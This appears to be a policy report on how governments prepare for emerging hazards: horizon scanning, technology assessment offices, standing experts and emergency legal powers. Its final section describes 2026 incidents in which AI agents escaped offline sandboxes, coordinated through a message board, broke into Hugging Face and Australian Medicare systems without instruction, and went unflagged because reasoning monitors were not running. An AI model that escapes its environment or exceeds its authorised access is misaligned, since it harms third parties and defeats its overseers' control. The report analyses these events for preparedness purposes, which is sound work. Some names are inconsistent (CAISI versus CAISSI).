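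The organisers can fairly reply that scans are meant to improve preparedness more than to predict accurately, as Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues. Scans are also very cheap. The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) put the annual budget at £9,000, excluding the participating experts' time. One useful warning in twenty years could repay the cost many times over, provided someone acts on it.

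A horizon scan can't serve as a government's full list of dangers, because it is designed to leave out familiar ones. The conservation scans normally drop an issue if more than 55% of participants have heard of it. Mirror life appears in the 2026 edition, a year after 38 scientists who knew the subject closely published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. The scan brought the issue to ecologists who might otherwise have missed it.

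### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1972 to 1995. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president created it, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science*. The OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party.

A report usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. OTA's staff drew up a plan for the board to approve or reject. The staff then recruited an advisory panel of scientists, company representatives and others with a stake in the subject, who criticised the plan and later the drafts. Outside reviewers also read the draft, and the board voted on whether to release the final version. The process commonly took one to two years. Reports set out options for Congress and the probable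 effects of each, but didn't recommend one.

By 1995 OTA had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, or about 35 a year.

*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from 1993, was one of the assessments most relevant to the hazards here. It described the steps a country would need to take to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them, and examined which steps outsiders could detect. A legislator could use it to compare controls on very different weapons, which a specialist in any one of them would have found hard to do.

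OTA's best-known fight was over President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. In 1984 a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Defense Department wanted the paper withdrawn. OTA asked outside experts to review it and kept it in print after they supported it.

### Two accounts of its end

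Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the following September. Critics said it was partisan and slow. Some Republicans had distrusted it since the 1970s, when the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy was its first chairman, and the missile defence dispute had added to their distrust. A new Congress is elected every two years, so a committee might vote before its report arrived. The Senate Republican Policy Committee, quoted in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, also argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties.

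Defenders thought that Congress chose OTA because it was easy to cut. The new majority had promised to reduce the legislature's own staff before asking federal agencies to accept cuts. Few voters had heard of OTA, and closing it let members point to a whole agency they had abolished. The saving was tiny by federal standards. Amo Houghton, a Republican, led an effort to save OTA, and the House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final bill closed it.

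Critics were right that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was slow, but their complaint about bias is harder to support, since half the board that approved each release was Republican. OTA had been slow for twenty years without losing its budget, so slowness doesn't explain why Congress defunded it in 1995. The promise to cut congressional staff explains the timing better. Slow reports may explain why so few members fought for the office, particularly new members who had never asked it for anything.

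### What Congress has used since

GAO, the congressional auditor, took on some of the technology assessment work. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, counts 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The team also writes two-page explainers, including one on coronaviruses published in early March 2020, before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic.

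Members of Congress have tried several times to bring OTA back. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it would only need to fund the office again. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) mentions a bill to revive OTA from the 2003–04 Congress. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out. The law that funded Congress for 2026, passed in November 2025, also included no money for OTA.

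GAO's team is part of the difficulty because it weakens the case for a second office. The Congressional Research Service reports that when Congress commissioned a study in 2018 of the scientific advice it receives, the researchers did not evaluate reopening OTA because GAO was already building up its own capacity. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* also describes lingering doubts among conservatives about OTA's methods and reputation. Some people in Congress wanted something quicker than reports. The American Institute of Physics notes that those interviewed for the 2018 study asked for a standing list of experts they could call.

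GAO's team is safer than OTA was because it belongs to a large agency that Congress needs for other work, but it isn't entirely safe. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, although the final law kept funding level.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which dates from 1989, mostly writes short briefings that outside experts check before publication. One of its staff took part in the 2025 and 2026 conservation scans, which is a simple way to connect people who notice developments with people who advise legislators. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* finds that the government's own scanning is fragmented, because departments work separately and do not combine their findings.

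Germany's parliament has paid for a technology assessment office, known as TAB, since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and representatives of the parties agree on what it should study.

| Office | Who oversees it | Usual time for a report | Route to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (closed 1995) | Twelve legislators, half from each party | One to two years | Committees requested reports |
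| GAO's team | The head of GAO, who serves one 15-year term | Often more than a year, less for explainers | Reports and briefings to Congress |
| POST | Members of both houses and outside scientists | A few months | Briefings open to every member |
| TAB | An outside institute, with topics agreed between parties | One to two years | Reports go to a parliamentary committee |

TAB's staff are probably the best protected from pressure over their findings, since they work for a research institute, but the need for agreement between parties may keep some divisive subjects off its list. POST is faster than TAB, but a short briefing can't examine a question as deeply. Influence is the hardest to compare because these offices mostly describe options, so when a parliament picks one, it is hard to tell whether the report influenced the choice.

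### Year-long reports when capabilities change in months

MacAskill and Moorhouse think science could advance ten times as fast as it has. At that pace, 15 years' worth of progress at the old rate would happen during the 18 months an office might spend on a report. An office that took this long could not give useful advice on what the latest AI model can do. Short briefings can do better, particularly if they use test results from government institutes that evaluate AI.

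But the answers to some questions change slowly. In 2011 TAB published a study of what would happen in Germany if the power failed across several states for weeks. It worked through the consequences for telephones, water, fuel, food and hospitals, and found that within days the authorities would be unable to supply people with essentials. Many petrol stations, for example, couldn't pump fuel without mains power, even if their tanks were full.

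Those findings hold whether the cause is a storm or an AI agent that has broken into the grid's computers. They would go out of date if Germany changed its petrol stations, which takes years. An office with a few dozen analysts could therefore cover fast-moving subjects in short notes and save its long studies for consequences, laws and supply chains. It could also keep each report's team together to issue corrections every few months, which would be quicker than starting again.

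AI tools could also shorten the work, though by less than their speed suggests. Suppose reading and drafting take eight months of an 18-month study, and panels, reviews and approvals take ten. If AI made the reading and drafting ten times as fast, the report would still take almost 11 months. To finish in three months, the office would have to change its procedures, perhaps by having reviewers comment while the staff are still writing. Someone would also have to check the AI's work, because most of the AI-written economics papers mentioned earlier contained severe errors.

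Some participants in horizon scans already use generative AI. Before their 2026 workshop, Sutherland and colleagues discovered that participants had used it to prepare two of the 88 issues. The team examined those two more closely than the others, and neither made the final fifteen. This is weak evidence about the quality of AI's suggestions, because two issues chosen at random would both have missed the list more than two-thirds of the time.

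The number of suggestions may become a bigger problem than their quality. Scoring 88 issues already tires people, so the organisers give participants the list in different orders to keep fatigue from always affecting the same issues. An AI system could propose thousands of plausible issues. It could also help sort them by removing duplicates or checking whether a claimed breakthrough is backed by a published result. The experts could then discuss fewer issues, for more than ten minutes each.

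### What foresight adds against the six hazards

Early warning is most useful against mirror bacteria, because nobody has made them and governments may still have years to decide whether anyone should. Scans have also identified ways to make engineered pathogens and new chemical agents. The 2020 scan listed the possible use of brain-acting drugs as weapons, which it placed more than ten years away. Publishing these lists can also give attackers ideas, so officials may need to keep some findings private.

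Scans done every one to three years are too slow to keep up with new methods of cyber-attack, but a study like TAB's blackout report can show which services to protect first. TAB also published a long study of autonomous weapons in 2020. Drones have changed greatly since then, but the legal questions about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone have changed much less.

Scanning is the one measure that might get an unlisted hazard onto a list. A small scanning and assessment office is close to a no-regret preparation, because it costs little and legislators often need advice on technology even in ordinary years. But the office protects nobody by itself. A warning from it would have done little for California's respirators unless someone had also paid to maintain them.

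## Standing experts and emergency legal powers

A minister who receives a good warning still needs people who can find out what is happening, and the legal authority to act on what they find. Both are hard to create during a crisis. Security checks on a new adviser can take more than a year, and a law that officials write over a weekend may contain mistakes that outlast the emergency.

### Disease detectives

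The Epidemic Intelligence Service trains outbreak investigators at CDC, the American public health agency. The government founded the service in 1951, during the Korean War, partly because it feared a biological attack. Officers join for two years and learn on the job. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports 95 officers and 4,175 alumni.

Most of their work has nothing to do with weapons. In the 2025 fiscal year, officers helped Texas with a measles outbreak and Maryland with an outbreak involving newly emerging drugs. Others went to Alabama, where some patients had died after injections of an antibiotic and nobody knew why. Much of the method is the same each time, and investigators can start before anyone knows the cause. They decide what counts as a case, look for every case, and compare the people who fell ill with similar people who did not.

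The service also gives its officers contacts. More than 40 of the 95 work in state, local or tribal health departments, and alumni hold more than a third of state epidemiologist posts. Many return each year for the service's conference, according to Michigan Public (2025). An official who finds a strange illness may therefore already know whom to call in another state.

The contacts would probably survive even if the service closed, because its alumni would still know each other, though fewer would remain in work each year. The service itself seems less secure. In February 2025 the Trump administration cut about 1,300 CDC jobs, and early reports said the officers were among them. The agency then said that all the officers were still in their posts, according to Healio's *CDC disease detectives ‘remain in their positions,’ agency says* (2025). An exemption from a hiring freeze later saved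 the next class, as CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reported. The class for 2026 has 40 officers, down from 47.

In 1984, *Salmonella* made 751 people ill in Oregon, and state and CDC investigators correctly traced the outbreak to restaurant salad bars. They considered sabotage, but concluded that food workers had probably spread the bacteria. A year later, police learned that members of a religious group had poisoned the salads. The investigators knew how to trace an infection but had little experience with criminal cases. CDC and the FBI have since trained people to investigate such cases together.

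### Advisers on call

The British government's chief scientific adviser picks the members of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) to suit each crisis, so the group that advised on volcanic ash in 2010 was different from the one that advised on the Fukushima nuclear accident a year later. Between emergencies, SAGE keeps a small staff, a procedure for reaching a joint view and a route to ministers.

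SAGE first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, two months before the government ordered people to stay at home, so finding experts was not the main cause of the delay. The public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion while preparing for a pandemic. It also found that advisers had too little freedom to disagree and were prone to groupthink, which may help explain why Britain had planned mainly for influenza.

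The second report, in November 2025, praised the quality and speed of SAGE's advice but found that ministers had not made their objectives clear to the group. The inquiry recommended a register of experts for many kinds of emergency, with open calls for new experts. It also wanted the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to attend SAGE's meetings.

Critics had questioned the group's independence from the beginning. In April 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended some meetings, and the government did not publish a list of participants until May. A register would give the chief scientific adviser more experts to choose from, but the adviser would still choose them. Publishing the group's evidence promptly may be a better protection, because outside scientists can then point out what the group has missed.

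### Scientists attached to a treaty

The organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts from different member states. They serve in a personal capacity for up to six years and usually meet a few times a year. The board can set up a temporary group to study a new subject, and it prepares a long report before the treaty review held every five years.

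This arrangement suits questions that can take years to answer. The board spent years studying brain-acting chemicals before member states decided in 2021 that police use of them as aerosols was inconsistent with the treaty. But the board can only assess what it knows about. In 2013, five years before the Salisbury attack, it reported that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed, although several Western governments had reportedly studied them since the 1990s. Adding chemists to the board would not have helped unless those governments had shared what they knew.

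### The AI institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes jointly and often before release. Like the disease detectives, their staff practise on real cases, because companies keep producing new models. The institutes also cover several hazards at once. But companies give them access voluntarily, so a company could withhold a model when testing mattered most.

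The British institute is the stronger of the two. It has more than 100 technical staff and continued to publish test results in 2026. The US government recently renamed the American institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, a small fraction of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

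CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and members of Congress were asking why. In November it still had no permanent director.

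Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften or suppress the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but only the political interference would be hard for outsiders to detect, which is a reason for the centre to publish again.

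Some of CAISSI's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could also be used for harm. A government could use such results to decide which models need better safeguards, though a test of written answers does not show whether a novice could make a poison.

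It is also unclear who would take charge in a crisis. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal work on AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Senator Mark Warner complaining that nobody knew what authority its leader would have, or whether he would review advanced models.

### Bringing in AI experts within days

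Most people who understand the newest AI systems work for companies, universities and non-profits. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and two partner organisations, examines how the US government could borrow them in an emergency. It considers seven possible crises, including an attack through a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure. In crises like these, the government would need outside experts within days or weeks, but even its faster hiring routes usually take three to six months.

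Each of the three most promising routes has a drawback. One lets the government share the cost with an expert's employer but excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers. Another lets the government appoint consultants from companies, but those consultants cannot do work that regular employees already do. The third allows a wider range of work but doesn't let the government share the cost with the employer, so the expert may have to accept a large pay cut.

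Security clearance can take longer than hiring. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and can't get a clearance. Those who can may own shares in an AI company, which would create a conflict of interest. Few people would want to sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. AI companies might also refuse to lend their best staff, because they would probably need them in the same crisis.

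The most ambitious of the six recommendations from LawAI and its partners was a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear its members in advance, train them together and protect their jobs while they served. A cheaper proposal was to pay outside experts a retainer so that they would be available at short notice. Under either proposal, the government would spend money now to be able to call on experts later if it needed them.

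The White House has adopted part of this idea. In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the federal personnel office 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* interprets this as an admission that the government can't permanently hire the people a crisis would require. But officials could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone, and the memorandum provides no money. It also leaves open how the reserve would handle experts' shareholdings and citizenship, and employers who refuse to release their staff.

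Governments with a reserve would still need permanent staff to recognise the emergency, choose the right experts and understand their advice. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more top experts than current rules require, but hiring hundreds at AI companies' salaries would be expensive. A permanent core of perhaps a few dozen, with a larger reserve, seems more realistic.

### What experts can take to a new hazard

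Experts' contacts are useful against almost any hazard. An outbreak investigator who has worked with hospitals, police and laboratories can call the same people about a poison. Security clearances also carry over. A chemist cleared to read secret reports on nerve agents can often read reports on another weapon without new checks, although particularly sensitive material needs extra permission. Experts can also apply the same habits to a new hazard, such as recording uncertainty, testing rival explanations and writing advice that a minister can understand in five minutes.

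Expertise in one hazard mostly does not carry over to another. An epidemiologist can map the patients harmed when an intruder disables a hospital's computers but can't remove the intruder from the network. Officials may trust a familiar adviser on subjects outside that adviser's expertise, particularly when the adviser is already in the room. A standing group therefore needs a quick way to bring in specialists and someone responsible for identifying what expertise it lacks.

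A government could test its standing group of experts cheaply with exercises that begin with symptoms or broken equipment and don't reveal the cause. The organisers could time how long the group took to find the right specialist, get that person access to secret information and bring a decision to a minister. Exercises that always start with an influenza outbreak would not test these steps well.

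### From an emergency to an approved medicine

Medicines normally need years of evidence before anyone can sell them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow the use of a vaccine, drug, test or medical device sooner by issuing an emergency use authorisation. Congress created this power in its present form in 2004, and it works in six steps.

1. A cabinet member determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. In an outbreak, this is normally the health secretary, who must find that it could affect national security or Americans living abroad, and that it involves a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The homeland security and defence secretaries can make determinations about attacks.
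2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency authorisations for a type of product, such as tests or vaccines.
3. A company or agency sends FDA its evidence and asks for an authorisation.
4. FDA checks that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.
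5. FDA sets conditions. It usually requires information sheets for patients and reports of side effects.
6. The maker collects more evidence and applies for ordinary approval, which requires substantial evidence that the product works. The authorisation ends if FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the declaration.

For COVID-19, the health secretary made the determination on 4 February 2020 and a declaration covering vaccines in late March. Moderna applied on 30 November, and FDA authorised its vaccine 18 days later. Full approval followed on 31 January 2022, so the emergency power made the vaccine available more than 13 months earlier. The determination and declaration did not delay the vaccine because officials had finished both long before the trial results arrived.

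"May be effective" is a low standard for emergency authorisation. In March 2020 FDA relied on weak evidence to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation in June, after a large trial found no benefit. For COVID-19 vaccines, which healthy people would take, FDA asked for large trials and at least two months of follow-up for half the participants. The quality of an emergency authorisation therefore depends heavily on the officials who interpret the standard.

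The power can also slow a response. American hospitals normally used many tests of their own design without asking FDA. Once the emergency declaration for tests took effect in February 2020, FDA expected them to get an authorisation first. CDC's own test already had one, but a faulty component made it unreliable in many laboratories. Until 29 February, qualified laboratories had to wait for FDA to review their applications before they could begin testing. Health officials could have discovered in a rehearsal that the authorisation requirement would delay testing.

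### What the trigger words cover

Each emergency law states when a government may use it. Lawmakers usually write these conditions with past emergencies in mind, so the wording is worth checking against hazards that have not happened yet.

The US health secretary can declare a public health emergency when "a disease or disorder" presents one, or when one "otherwise exists". The second phrase is broad enough to cover hurricanes and wildfires, and probably a cyber-attack that closed hospitals. The declaration lasts 90 days unless the secretary renews it, and it mainly makes it easier to move money and staff and to waive some health rules.

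The Stafford Act, the main American disaster law, allows two kinds of declaration. The president can declare an emergency on "any occasion or instance" when states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster declaration brings more aid but requires a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. President Trump declared COVID-19 a major disaster in every state, but lawyers could argue about whether an engineered virus was a "natural" catastrophe. A cyber-attack would count if it started a fire, but might not if it only cut off the water supply.

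The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has defined national defense to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the president can use the act without a war or a declared emergency. In 2020 the government used it to order ventilators from General Motors. The act can't supply goods that no manufacturer knows how to make.

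Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 defines an emergency mainly by the damage it threatens rather than by its cause. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens "serious damage to human welfare", which includes death, illness, and disruption to food, energy, money or communications. Serious damage to the environment also counts, as does war or terrorism that threatens national security. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow.

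The International Health Regulations bind most of the world's countries. Amendments from 2024, in force since September 2025, added an alert called a pandemic emergency. It applies only to a communicable disease that has spread widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The World Health Organization's older international alert can cover illness from any source, including a chemical, but the recommendations issued under it are not binding. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

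The table shows how these words would probably apply to the six hazards. No court has ruled on most of these cases.

| Power | Probably covers | Might cover | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency use authorisation | Engineered pathogens, mirror bacteria, new chemical agents | Autonomous weapons, for treating soldiers; some unlisted hazards | Cyber-attack |
| US public health emergency | Engineered pathogens, mirror bacteria, new chemical agents | The other three, if they badly damage health | – |
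| Stafford Act emergency | All five listed hazards | An unlisted hazard | – |
| Stafford Act major disaster | Autonomous weapons that cause explosions | The other five, depending on the damage | – |
| Defense Production Act | All five, if companies can supply something useful | An unlisted hazard | – |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | All five, if the damage is serious | An unlisted hazard | – |
| International pandemic emergency | Engineered pathogens that spread widely | Mirror bacteria or an unlisted hazard, if the disease is communicable | New chemical agents, cyber-attack, autonomous weapons |

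(The entry about soldiers reflects a 2017 change to the law. The next year, FDA authorised a freeze-dried plasma for troops who were bleeding heavily.)

Laws that define an emergency by its damage cover unexpected hazards better than laws that list causes. But a law can cover a hazard without giving officials anything useful to do about it. A Stafford Act declaration after a cyber-attack could pay for generators and emergency workers, but it wouldn't repair the software. In 2021 Congress created a separate declaration for significant cyber incidents, with a fund to help victims respond.

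None of the American powers in the table clearly lets officials order a company to take an AI model offline. The Biden administration based its proposed reporting rule for AI companies on the Defense Production Act. Winter and Bullock note that some conservatives objected to this legal basis, though the companies did not object to the basic idea. After AI agents escaped their developers' controls in the summer of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI (2026) called for mandatory reports of serious incidents and a government power to investigate them. Such a power would give an emergency team facts that a declaration alone can't provide.

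A broad power may also stay unused. Ministers have never made emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, even for COVID-19. They used an older public health law instead, and asked Parliament to pass a new one within days. The older law let them order people to stay at home on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on those rules until May. The Civil Contingencies Act was the least attractive option to the government because it was the most carefully limited, and its regulations would have lapsed unless both houses approved them within seven days.

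### Keeping emergency powers temporary

Governments often keep emergency powers longer than the original crisis seems to justify. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force because presidents have renewed it every year. The usual safeguards are an expiry date, a legislative vote before any renewal, and a right to challenge the government in court. An expiry date is weak if the official who holds the power can renew it alone, and courts can take months to rule. The British COVID-19 inquiry recommended time limits and regular reports to parliaments on how ministers had used their powers.

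Emergency powers can be misused as well as last too long. Winter and Bullock point to a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for use against foreign enemies or in wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. But they accept that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. A law could reduce the risk by requiring officials to publish their reasons and by limiting each order to what the emergency requires.

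### Experts and powers against the six hazards

Existing arrangements work best against engineered pathogens, because there are trained investigators and a tested way to authorise medicines for them. They are less useful against mirror bacteria, because no doctor has treated an infection caused by them. The chemical weapons board can advise on new agents over months or years, but victims of a nerve agent need help within minutes.

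The case for an AI reserve is clearest for cyber-attacks, because the people with the right skills mostly work outside government. Against autonomous weapons, a government would depend mainly on its armed forces and police, and emergency powers could help them buy equipment faster.

Contacts, advance clearances and damage-based laws have the greatest advantage over specialised preparations when the hazard is not one of the six listed. They cost little compared with a vaccine factory, and governments can use them in ordinary emergencies. A reserve of cleared experts who hold regular exercises is therefore close to a no-regret preparation. Broad legal powers come close only with strong limits, because a government can misuse them even if none of the six hazards arrives.

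## The 2026 cyber incidents as a test of general preparation

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of real organisations without being told to. The harm was limited, but the incidents give some evidence of how well preparations work when one of the six hazards begins to appear.

### Which hazard came first

OpenAI grades its models by how much harm they could do in fields such as biology and cyber-security, and its highest grade is Critical. A model reaches that grade in cyber-security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this grade for GPT-6 Astra,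 its next main model. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach the grade. It released Astra two days later.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, one grade below Critical. This was a precaution, since the company had no firm proof that the agent was that capable. It first treated a model as High in cyber-security in February 2026. A government that took the first warning as a forecast of the first emergency would have prepared for a biological attack, but the break-ins of summer 2026 were all cyber-attacks.

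Even a Critical model such as GPT-6 Astra has limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that Astra solved 39% of the company's hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

### Two break-ins

In May and June OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. Many of the models' agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of its teams noticed some of this in late May. The managers handling a related outage in early July did not know how serious it was, so the company repaired the damaged system and resumed its cyber-security tests.

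The tests included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents searched for the answers on other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents shared a message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They entered several internal systems, obtained some private data and stole login details. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models.

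A break-in in Australia had happened three weeks earlier but became known much later. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or agents get in | 11 July | 19 June |
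| OpenAI notices | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The victim notices | By 16 July, by itself | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| The public learns of the break-in | 16 July | Late September |

The email about Medicare went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

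The Medicare portal was one of several targets. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents.

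### What Britain's institute found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already been measuring these abilities. One of its measures is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete in 80% of attempts. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew about threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that two newer models had exceeded even the faster trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the 32-step simulated attack described above in six of ten attempts, and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

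Those networks had weak defences. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a better-protected simulated company, whose designers had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

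The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

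### What helped

Hugging Face's own security team did the most to end the July intrusion. The company noticed the attack through software that used AI to sort through security alerts. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login details. They also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details its agents had used, it learned that the company had already done so.

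Public disclosure probably helped too, though the evidence is less direct. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian break-ins during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. At the inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without the company's email. But OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, so it might have started a similar review even if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

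Outside evaluators found a problem with Astra that the developer's tests had missed. Before releasing the model, OpenAI tried to tempt it into attacking the systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of trials and Astra never did. Four weeks later AISI published a different simulation, in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. If OpenAI had been the only tester, customers and governments would have known only the reassuring result.

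Outside experts were also available quickly after the July incident. By 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, were working on an assessment. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warning signs in May, which OpenAI described in its own account.

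### What was missing or slow

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning for dangerous plans, but it was not running the software on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring. It still suggests that the most useful missing measure was to run monitoring software OpenAI already had.

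Restricted release could not have prevented either break-in, since both involved internal agents without the usual public safeguards. Nor could government tests that take place only before a model goes on sale. AISI had published a test in March of whether agents could escape from closed computer environments, but nobody was obliged to use it. Checks during development would have been more relevant, although it is only an inference that an outside inspector would have found what OpenAI's own staff overlooked.

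Restricting Astra may be more useful against deliberate misuse. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's own trials, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The protection is temporary, because the NCSC expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

Companies are also trying to give defenders a head start. In April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let technology suppliers use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their products before attackers found them. An NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* said that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover. Nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented. Someone also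 has to check each finding and make the repair, so a small organisation could receive more findings than its staff can handle.

The NCSC now advises organisations to repair known flaws within hours. That is sensible, but it would probably not have stopped the two break-ins, because the agents used flaws that the owners did not know about. Early access to a strong model might have helped Hugging Face find those flaws first. (This too is an inference, since nobody has run the experiment.)

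Defenders may also be unable to use AI models when they need them. After commercial models refused to analyse the July attack, Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model checked and ready on their own computers before an emergency. Defenders outside the US face another risk, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), because the US government has shown that it can order companies to withdraw their models.

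Reporting was slowest in the Medicare case. The news took 92 days to travel from the break-in to the prime minister's office.

- Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident.
- Another 29 passed before it told Services Australia.
- The last nine passed inside the Australian government.

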